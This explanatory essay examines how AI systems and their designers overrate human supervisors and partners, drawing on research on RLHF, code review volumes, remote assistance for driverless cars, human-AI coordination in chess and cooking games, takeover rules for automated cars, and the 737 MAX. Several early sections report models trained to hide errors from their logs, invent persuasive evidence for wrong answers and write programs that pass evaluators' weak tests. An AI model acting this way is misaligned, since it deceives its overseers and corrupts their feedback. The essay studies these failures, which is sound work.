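| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.5 |

Training on these choices teaches the assistant to hide errors. Training stops rewarding this only if the evaluator believes that more than two thirds of empty logs conceal a failure. When Lang and colleagues trained a simple program on a simulated evaluator's choices, the program switched behaviour at exactly the point their theory predicted.

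They also prove that if training produces the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator, but a different behaviour is really the best and looks worse, the trained system must show at least one of two faults compared with that best behaviour. In *deceptive inflation*, the evaluator overestimates the work by more on average, which makes the work look better. In *overjustification*, the evaluator underestimates the work by less, but the work itself is worse. For example, an evaluator may suspect that an empty log means the assistant did nothing, so the assistant learns to print long logs that the user doesn't want. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

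The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same record, that evaluators choose according to the formula, and that the algorithm has unlimited comparisons to learn from. It also assumes that evaluators don't know how the system generally behaves. Someone who knew exactly how it behaves and reasoned perfectly could give feedback that is correct on average without looking at any record. The theorem shows what goes wrong under these conditions, but not how often they hold in real training.

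One repair is to give the algorithm a model of the evaluator that includes what they can see. In four tests with simulated evaluators, ordinary RLHF learned the wrong behaviour every time, while the repaired version learned the right behaviour in three of the four. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck. Even with this repair, some information never reaches the feedback. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppresses errors, the algorithm can't learn from the evaluator's choices what they think of suppressing them. A developer would also need to know what each evaluator believes when they see each record, although small mistakes about this do little harm when the feedback is otherwise complete.

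### A question to a remote assistant

Driverless taxis sometimes rely on a person elsewhere to interpret a scene, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating a case in which the person's answer was wrong. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for an oncoming school bus on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

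The NTSB has not yet determined a cause, and its account does not state what the remote assistant could see. The assistant may have had a poor view of the lights, or a good view but too little time or attention. The case is therefore consistent with a machine asking for a judgement that a person can't reliably give, but it does not prove that this happened. The question was also badly worded because it combined two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

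The car had correctly stopped, but the person's answer reversed that decision. How much an answer should count depends on how reliable the person is. As an invented example, suppose the car is 90% sure that the signals are on, and remote assistants answer such questions correctly 90% of the time. A "No" should then lower the car's confidence to 50%, and it should keep waiting. If the car's software assumes that assistants are right 99.9% of the time, the same "No" lowers its confidence to below 1%, and it drives on. The NTSB does not describe how Waymo's software weighs an answer.

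A month before the incident, Waymo had told regulators about a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that Austin school officials have counted at least 19 violations by Waymo cars around school buses, and that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about the industry's use of remote assistants.

### Judging answers against the clock

People can sometimes supervise work they couldn't have done themselves, because checking a solution is often easier than producing one. A powerful computer may be unable to find the two large prime numbers that multiply to a given number, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them on a calculator that handles enough digits. If most work were like this, a person's limited skill would matter much less.

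Lang and colleagues cite an experiment in which the advantage failed, although the evaluators had all the information they needed. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering to judge answers about long passages. For each question, a language model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and the evaluator had three minutes to decide which was correct. In a second task, ten computer science and electronic engineering students judged whether programs solved a given problem. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. In both tasks, evaluators judged work from a model's pre-RLHF and post-RLHF versions without knowing which version had produced it.

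| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after training | All judgements that were wrong, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages: earlier ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages: users' general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs: passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

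After training, people approved of the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more correct. In the first row, people were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. They checked the trained models' answers no less carefully. Those reading passages used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

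The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were also harder to read, so the students had to rely on tests, which the programs tended to pass. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but programs like it typically failed the first test an evaluator tried.

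The training reward explains much of this. In a pilot study, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. This trained the model to satisfy hurried evaluators. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. A developer who treats approval as a measure of correctness overrates the evaluators, and training then rewards the model for errors they miss.

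The models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Wen and colleagues also kept the time limits fixed and did not compare evaluators of different ability, so we don't know how much extra time or greater expertise would have helped. But the mechanism does not depend on model size. A more capable model could learn to answer correctly more often and also to make its remaining errors harder to find.

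Misleading AI predictions can worsen judgments that people would have made well on their own. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. Compared with working without the AI, participants were 53% to 67% better at distinguishing emergencies from other cases when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

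The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses found easy without it, and participants who saw its predictions misjudged those cases too. They apparently could not tell reliably when a prediction was wrong, and the researchers found no sign that they were making less effort or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. A designer who expects nurses to catch the algorithm's errors because they can judge the same patients correctly unaided would overrate their ability to do so once they have seen its prediction.

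### More changes than people can read

Even a check that takes much less time than the work becomes a problem if the amount of work grows enough. Software companies usually have a colleague review each *pull request*, a proposed change to the code. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

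Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. A reviewer with 300 minutes for 20 changes can give each one 15 minutes. With 2.09 times as many changes and no extra time, each would get about 7 minutes. The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so for a change of median length, the reviewer's time per line would fall from 26 seconds to 7.

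Across the company, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of human reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by letting AI tools do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |
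| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| People approved it without writing a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

As the review load grew, the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

Even a careful reviewer may approve a change without comment, either because they found nothing wrong or because an AI tool had already pointed out the small faults that people used to comment on. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects and long-term problems. The company was also an unusually favourable setting, with no limits on spending for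 AI tools.

The problem at this company was the total volume of changes. Reviewers were no more lenient with AI-written changes than with others. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those written by AI received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging.

Evidence from public software projects is mixed. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written in popular projects. Agents had also written 72% of the review comments. Maintainers may read a change without leaving a record, so the share that nobody read is probably below 61%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Those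 from contributors who owned little of the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although one might expect newcomers' work to need more checking.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and gives a less alarming picture. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, which suggests it depends more on who uses AI heavily than on how reviewers treat AI code in general. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

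People who do engage with AI-written code may work harder to review it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations. In these, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. But He and colleagues found no such increase at their company.

### What an approval is worth

Coding agents also ask for permission before actions such as running a command or deleting a file. Someone who has approved dozens of harmless requests has little reason to read the next one, a problem often called *approval fatigue*. The code-review studies did not examine permission requests, so the doubling of silent approvals is only indirect evidence of approval fatigue with such requests. Both kinds of approval raise the question of what a system may conclude when a person agrees.

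Suppose 10% of an agent's changes contain a serious fault. A careful reviewer stops 80% of the faulty changes and approves all the sound ones, so an approved change has a 2.2% chance of being faulty. If a tired reviewer approves everything, the chance is still 10%. An agent that records "approved" in both cases and then builds on the result overrates the tired reviewer. It could correct for this by using observable signs, such as whether the reviewer opened the file or approved 200 lines in four seconds.

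At the company that He and colleagues studied, the overrating came from management's target, which defined success as the number of merged pull requests. A merged change counted the same whether a person had examined it or just clicked a button. The researchers did not measure what, if anything, the AI tools assumed about reviewers.

### Proofs for computers and proofs for people

Mathematics allows an unusually clear comparison because a computer can check some proofs completely, while others need an expert reader. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing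 in ChatGPT Pro.

According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People have to check the other 58%. If each family has one main result and a specialist needs 40 hours to check it, which is a guess, this would take about 8,600 hours, or more than four years of full-time work.

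Readers found problems immediately, and the day after the release OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 more, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports, citing Retraction Watch. These counts reflect what people managed to examine in a day, so we can't infer from them how many errors remain.

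Some of the papers may be too hard to follow for the people who need to check them. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". The mathematician also consulted ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, which dismissed at least one of the prominent results as a hallucination. A reader who can't follow the proof can't easily tell whether to believe the model that produced it or the one that dismissed it.

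OpenAI had set a higher standard two months earlier, in August 2026, when it announced solutions to ten longstanding problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with a 249-page manuscript and a complete Lean proof of each result. Quartz (2026) notes that the proofs contained no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean. A mathematician could therefore use a computer to recheck all ten proofs without understanding how they worked.

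Lean can confirm that a formal proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, but a person still has to check that this statement means the same as the original problem. Suppose a translation mistake restricts a theorem to numbers that are both even and odd. No such numbers exist, so the theorem is trivially true and Lean will accept a proof of it. People must also judge whether a result is new and whether it matters. But comparing a short formal statement with the original problem is usually far less work than reading the whole proof, so formalisation can make the checking manageable for a person.

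Figures from the same release cycle support the view that checking is easier than producing. OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to develop a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, and that formalisation and verification took another 17 hours. Checking took about a fifth as long, but only because the proof could be put in a form that a computer could check. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that for research problems without such a form, correctness "is hard to establish without expert review".

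### Fitting the work to the people who check it

Most software, medical advice and policy analysis has no equivalent of Lean, so developers need other ways to make outputs easier to check. One idea is to train a model against a weaker judge, such as a smaller model, in the hope that people can verify whatever the judge can. This can go wrong, as it did in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, where training a model to pass two simple tests, in effect a very weak judge, produced programs that people found harder to assess. For the idea to work, the reward has to depend on whether the judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, including incorrect answers written to look right, and not just on whether the judge approves.

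Adding supporting information is not enough either. In the experiment with nurses, the AI could highlight the data relevant to a patient's condition, but combining these highlights with its predictions made no significant difference. This agrees with Berger and colleagues' finding that explanations tended to help only in experiments where people also learned which answers were correct.

At one company, using AI to review AI's work has let code keep moving through review without a rise in the share of changes that developers had to reverse, although the number of reversals grew with the volume of code. It is much less clear whether AI review catches the faults that people would have caught, and He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers. Lang and colleagues mention the option of combining many easy judgements based on partial records with fewer,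 more demanding ones based on everything that happened. The more demanding judgements can reveal what the others miss, such as errors that an assistant has kept out of its log.

The remaining remedy is to produce no more than people can check. He and colleagues recommend that companies plan review capacity as carefully as output. They suggest setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keeping track of code that people no longer read. The company's experience doesn't test these recommendations, because the company kept pace by routing work around human reviewers.

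A limit can apply to only some changes. The reviewer with 300 minutes and about 42 changes could spend 15 minutes on each of the 20 riskiest and leave the rest to automated checks. This is better than spending 7 minutes on every change if a hurried reading finds almost nothing. It is worse if most faults are visible at a glance or if nobody can tell in advance which changes are risky. A company could test this by planting known faults and measuring how many its reviewers catch in 7 minutes and in 15.

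Limits also conflict with other goals. An advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study had urged AI companies to publish mathematical results promptly and to disclose the model, prompts and computing power used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Prompt publication lets others build on a result and tells researchers which problems an AI may already have solved, but it also means that results come out as fast as the model produces them. OpenAI has promised clearer writing and better citations in future releases and has offered to fund workshops on the results. These steps would make the results easier to read and bring in more readers, without slowing the rate of publication.

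## When the person cannot carry out the plan or take over in time

A person can understand a plan, agree with it and still be unable to do their part. An AI system that relies on someone to complete a task therefore needs to estimate how likely they are to succeed.

Suppose an AI can choose between two plans. Plan A is worth 0.9 if its human partner carries out their part and 0.3 if they don't. Plan B is worth 0.75 either way. If the partner succeeds with probability *p*, the average value of plan A is:

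0.9 × *p* + 0.3 × (1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.6 × *p*

Plan A is better only if *p* is above 75%. An AI that assumes 95% expects plan A to be worth 0.87 and chooses it. If the true figure is 50%, the team gets 0.60 on average, 0.15 less than plan B would have given.

Overestimating the partner does no harm here if their true chance of success is also above 75%, because plan A is then still the right choice. But overrating the partner can lose more than underrating them. Choosing plan A with a partner who never succeeds loses 0.45, while choosing plan B with one who always succeeds loses only 0.15. With other numbers, underrating the partner could be the worse mistake.

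### Chess with a weaker partner

Chess players often play a move that a strong engine recommends and then find that they can't follow it up. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) tested whether an engine could win more games by taking a weaker partner into account. They call an AI *skill-compatible* if a much weaker player could take over from it at any point and still do well.

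Their strong engine was Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero that plays far above human level. The weak partner was Maia 1100, a program trained on human games to imitate players rated 1100 on the website Lichess, who are better than about 20% of the site's players. Maia picks its moves without searching ahead.

The researchers used two variants of chess in which a strong and a weak player share one side of the board. In the tag-team variant, a coin flip before each move decides which player makes it, and they can't consult. The strong player may begin an attack that the weak one has to finish. In the hand-and-brain variant, the strong player names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak player decides which knight to move and where. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he names the piece for a weaker partner, he often passes over the best move for one that suits the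 partner.

Hamade and colleagues built three agents to play the strong role. The look-ahead agent considers all four outcomes of the next two coin flips, uses models of the other players to predict their moves, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece. The tree agent searches many moves ahead, as Leela does, but uses Maia's judgement to guide the search. The attuned agent is a copy of Leela that the researchers trained further on games between teams of Leela and Maia.

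Each agent teamed up with Maia 1100 against a team of Leela and Maia 1100. A win counts as one point and a draw as half, so two equal teams would each get 50% of the points.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead agent | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
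| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three agents beat Leela's team in both variants. (Elsewhere the paper reports 55.0% and 56.0% for the look-ahead and attuned agents in hand and brain, which doesn't change the conclusion.) Greater playing strength doesn't explain these wins, since Leela easily beat all three agents in ordinary chess. The last row of the table shows that a partner weaker than Leela and more similar to Maia does not necessarily do better. When Maia took the strong player's role, the two partners were as similar as possible, and they lost badly.

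Leela normally chooses a move as if play will continue at its own level. In these games, that amounts to overrating the partner who may have to make the next move.

### Helping a partner and trapping an opponent

The researchers also measured how much each move reduced a team's chance of winning. In the tag-team games, the look-ahead agent's own moves reduced it by an average of 1.37 percentage points, 0.21 more than the 1.16 points for Leela's moves. But its partner's moves reduced it by an average of 3.37 points, 0.84 less than the 4.21 points for the identical Maia on Leela's team.

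This gap overstates how much the agent helped its partner, because the agent also set traps for the Maia on the other team. To separate the two effects, Hamade and colleagues built one version that could only set traps, which won 62.5% of the points, and another that could only help its partner, which won 57.0%. Helping a weak partner was therefore enough to beat Leela's team, but exploiting a weak opponent won more points.

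The other agents relied even less on helping their partners. The attuned agent had no measurable immediate effect on the quality of its partner's moves. In hand and brain, the tree agent made its partner's moves slightly worse and gained by provoking mistakes from the other team. A driver or nurse who works with an AI usually has no opponent, so the 57.0% result is the most relevant here.

### The wrong model of the partner

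One test in the chess study changes little besides the machine's estimate of its partner. The researchers built a second set of agents for Maia 1900, which imitates much better players than Maia 1100 does, and then paired them with Maia 1100. The look-ahead agent from this set won 55.0% of the tag-team points, compared with 66.5% for the version built for Maia 1100. The weak player and the rules were the same, so the score was 11.5 percentage points lower because the agent expected too much of the weak players on both teams.

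Underestimating the partner hurt the results about as much as overestimating it. When paired with Maia 1900, the look-ahead agent won 65.5% of its games if it was built for that partner and 53.0% if it was built for the weaker Maia 1100.

Across all the agents and both variants, underrating the partner did more damage than overrating them. Agents built for the stronger player always beat Leela's team when paired with the weaker one, but agents built for the weaker player lost in three of six cases when paired with the stronger one. The opponent probably explains why this seems to contradict the finding from robotics that guessing low is safer. Hamade and colleagues suggest that agents built for weak players take risks to set traps, which backfire against opponents who see through them.

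An accurate estimate of a partner's skill may also not be enough. The researchers weakened another engine, Stockfish, until it played about as well as Maia 1100 but in a very different style. With this partner, the look-ahead agent built for Maia estimated the skill level correctly but predicted the wrong mistakes, and it won only 44.0% of the points.

A rough model of the partner can still help if the partner makes broadly human mistakes. The researchers tested the look-ahead agent with programs that imitate 23 individual Lichess players, giving it only the general version of Maia closest to each player's rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it beat Leela's team significantly with 18 of the 23. In a separate test with two players, an agent with a model of the specific player won 68% and 66.5% of the points, while one with a general model won 57% and 53%.

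All of these partners were programs. In the main test, the look-ahead agent predicted its partner's moves using a copy of that partner, which is impossible with a person. People may also tire, or change how they play once they notice what their partner is doing. Hamade and colleagues say the next step is to run experiments with human chess players.

### Sharing a kitchen with an AI

Experiments with people have mostly used the cooking game Overcooked. In its simplest version, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and serve it. They can't stand in the same place, so a cook who misjudges the other's next move will often block the other's path.

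Developers can train an agent for such games by self-play, in which it practises with copies of itself. Carroll, Shah, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, compared self-play agents with agents trained to work with a simple model of human play. The self-play agents did very well with their own copies, but with the human model they did significantly worse than the other agents. The pattern was the same but weaker in a study with real people.

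Carroll and colleagues repeated the comparison with a program that plans its moves instead of learning them. Accounting for the human partner helped this program only if it had the exact human model it would play with. Similarly, in chess, the look-ahead agent lost much of its advantage when its model of the partner was wrong.

According to Carroll and colleagues, agents trained this way can fail because they assume that their partner is optimal or similar to them. A self-play agent may overrate its partner, for example by leaving an onion for a person who can't fetch it in time. Or the person may be fast enough but used to walking round the kitchen in the other direction, in which case the two lack an agreed way of working.

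People may also have goals that lower the score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a cook who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes. Researchers had trained the cook's AI partner with a varied pool of partners, but all of them made the higher-scoring onion soup. The AI ignored the cook's choice and added onions to the tomatoes, which made the soup worthless.

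In much of the later research, agents train with a wider range of partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent with partners that followed different habits and tested it with 25 people. In one kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to score higher with participants than an expert human partner did (p = .045). *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained agents with many kinds of imperfect partners and tested them with 40 people. These agents coordinated well with people, but teams that included a person still generally scored lower than all-AI teams.

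The researchers attribute the lower scores in that last result to differences in how much Overcooked the participants had played. A beginner will lower almost any team's score, so the result doesn't show that the agents overrated their partners. Most of these studies therefore pair the same people with different agents.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have also made the tests more demanding. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used games of 2,400 steps, compared with 400 or 600 in many earlier studies, to give agents time to adapt to their partners during a game. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) limited each player's view of the kitchen, so an agent couldn't assume the person had seen what it had. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) included teams of two people and one AI. In *Unifying Partner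 and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played with six types of agent and rated how well each adapted to them and how often it got in their way.

Scores can also hide how the partners share the work. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) found that people who played with an AI tended to take over serving the dishes and leave the onions to the AI, while the team's performance stayed the same. If people adapt to an agent, a steady score isn't good evidence that the agent has adapted to them.

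### Ten seconds to take back a car

A driver who takes back control of a car may have only one chance to get it right, unlike an Overcooked player, who loses a few points for a mistake and can try again. In *conditionally automated driving*, the car drives itself in certain conditions and the driver may do something else, but must take over when the car signals.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for approving cars that can do this on motorways and similar roads. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. *ALKS*, a guide from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, explains that the original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, which made the technology mainly a traffic-jam assistant. The amended version allows speeds of up to 130 km/h and lane changes.

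When the car reaches a situation it can't handle, it has to issue a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over. It keeps driving in the meantime and must intensify the warning within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before it starts stopping, unless the car or its driving system has a severe failure, in which case it may start immediately.

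For an event known in advance, such as the exit where its route leaves the motorway, the car must issue the takeover demand early enough to stop before the event if nobody takes over. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs another 160 metres to stop at the usual braking limit for this manoeuvre, so it must issue the demand more than half a kilometre ahead unless it slows down first. At 60 km/h, the distance is about 200 metres.

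If an unexpected event leaves less time, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake hard or steer away itself. The rules therefore don't rely on a driver who was just watching a film to prevent an immediate crash.

### Reacting is quicker than understanding

Ten seconds seems ample when compared with average measured takeover times. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average times from 129 studies. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles. Records of 1,143 takeovers from four car manufacturers had an even shorter mean of 1.14 seconds.

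Average takeover times in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds, so those drivers had little reason to hurry. Drivers also differ greatly within a single experiment, and most distributions of takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. For example, if the times averaged 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 2 and followed a lognormal curve, a common shape for such data, about one driver in 22 would need more than 7 seconds and one in 90 more than 10. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions come from these outliers, which an average does not show.

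The experiments may also make drivers look more capable than they would be on an ordinary journey. Almost all the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected used simulators, and the participants knew they were in an experiment. Drivers responded faster if they had already taken over once in the same experiment, but someone who owns such a car may face their first takeover after months of uneventful driving. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device or doing a task that required looking away from the road. They responded faster to warnings they could hear or feel than to purely visual ones. The researchers found no consistent effect of age.

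Drivers also take longer to respond when they have more warning. Zhang and colleagues cite a review by Eriksson and Stanton in which the mean response time rose from 1.14 seconds with a three-second warning to 3.04 seconds with a seven-second warning. So a fast response to a short warning doesn't show that the driver was ready. Liang and colleagues report that people with too little time tend to overreact, for example by braking or steering too hard.

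The usual measure of takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate action, such as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. At that point, the driver may not know whether there is a car in the next lane. Researchers often test a seven-second warning, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers are still poorly aware of their surroundings with that much time.

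No single figure covers how long people need to regain awareness. The studies in the review recommend total warnings of 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the situation. Using the studies that also reported takeover times, Liang and colleagues calculated that the recommended warning was 6 seconds longer than the average takeover time, for an average total of a little under 9 seconds. The 10 seconds in Regulation 157 is longer than this total but shorter than the longest recommendations. In one study, older drivers preferred a 45-second warning to a 15-second one.

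Always warning drivers much earlier wouldn't solve this, because they may take the warning for a false alarm and ignore it if nothing seems wrong yet. In one experiment, seven seconds of warning was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that, instead of following a fixed rule, the car predict each driver's takeover time as it drives and add a buffer. With a six-second buffer, a driver watching the road who needs two seconds would get eight, and one busy with a phone who needs five would get eleven. The proposal still needs testing, and if the car predicts too short a time, the warning could again come too late.

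### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The clearest case of designers expecting too much of people in an emergency comes from aviation. People at Boeing estimated what pilots could do, using guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The system involved was conventional automation that followed fixed rules and had no model of the pilot.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. A high reading from either of two sensors was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would act again five seconds later if the reading stayed high.

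In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both cases, a sensor gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines what Boeing expected pilots to do if MCAS activated by mistake. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the problem and could counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately adjust the aircraft to relieve the force on the controls, and follow a memorised emergency procedure if necessary.

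Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would. The pilots saw a wheel in the cockpit turn, felt the controls become heavier and noticed the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor, which in a real aircraft would also have set off other warnings. On both accident flights, the crew had to recognise the tail surface's movement while the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes, and alerts flagged the disagreement.

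The test result affected the rest of the design. Because Boeing expected pilots to respond in time, it classed a mistaken activation as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". This category determined which safety requirements the system had to meet. In terms of the two plans, Boeing assumed a high *p* and so gave too little weight to what would happen if the pilots did not respond as expected.

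On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same fault, switched off the electric control of the tail surface and continued to their destination. On the accident flight, the crew countered more than 20 automatic nose-down movements over six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. On the Ethiopian flight, the crew discussed the cutoff switches and appear to have used them, but the aircraft was still out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutoff position about half a minute before the crash. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

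The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. Its report is about the assessment process and relies on preliminary findings, so it does not establish what caused the crashes. It also doesn't show that the crews lacked ordinary skill. Any of these pilots might have recognised the fault if it had occurred alone, as it did in the simulator. People's abilities depend on what else they have to deal with, so an estimate from an easy situation can overrate them in a harder one.

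Giving pilots more information did not prevent the second accident, the Ethiopian crash. In November 2018, four months earlier, the FAA had ordered a change to the flight manual that described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to leave the cutoff switches off for the rest of the flight.

The NTSB's seven recommendations to the FAA included requiring manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a fault, developing better methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and setting standards for cockpit systems that show which action is most urgent. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already noted that manufacturers had no method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design. The news site HeraldNet also reported a suggestion that tests should include regular airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots, because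 the test pilots' performance could make a design look safer than it would be in service.

### Checking whether the driver is ready

The chess and Overcooked agents practised thousands of times with models of their partners, but a car has to assess a particular driver at a particular moment. Regulation 157 therefore requires the car to monitor whether the driver is available. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car must prompt them to take over.

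The car must also look for signs that the driver is awake and able to respond, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two such signs in the past 30 seconds, it must treat the driver as unavailable and give a warning straight away. If the driver hasn't reacted after 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

Under these limits, if a driver fell asleep just after showing the required signs, the car could take 30 seconds to notice, warn the driver for another 15 and wait at least 10 more before starting to stop. At 130 km/h, it would travel about two kilometres in those 55 seconds. The delay is acceptable only because the car can keep driving safely in the meantime.

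Signs of wakefulness are also weak evidence that the driver knows what is happening on the road, since someone absorbed in a film still blinks and moves their head. The rules partly address this by requiring the car to switch off entertainment on its own screens when it issues a transition demand, but this has no effect on a phone or a book. Liang and colleagues consider physical readiness and gaze direction well-tested predictors of takeover time, and measures such as heart rate promising but less reliable.

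### A stop that needs no driver

Monitoring helps the car estimate whether the driver can take over, and a safe stop reduces the harm if that estimate is wrong. Under Regulation 157, the car must stop without the driver's help, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s², and turn on its hazard lights. It must choose the safest stopping place it can reach. The driver can take control at any point during the manoeuvre.

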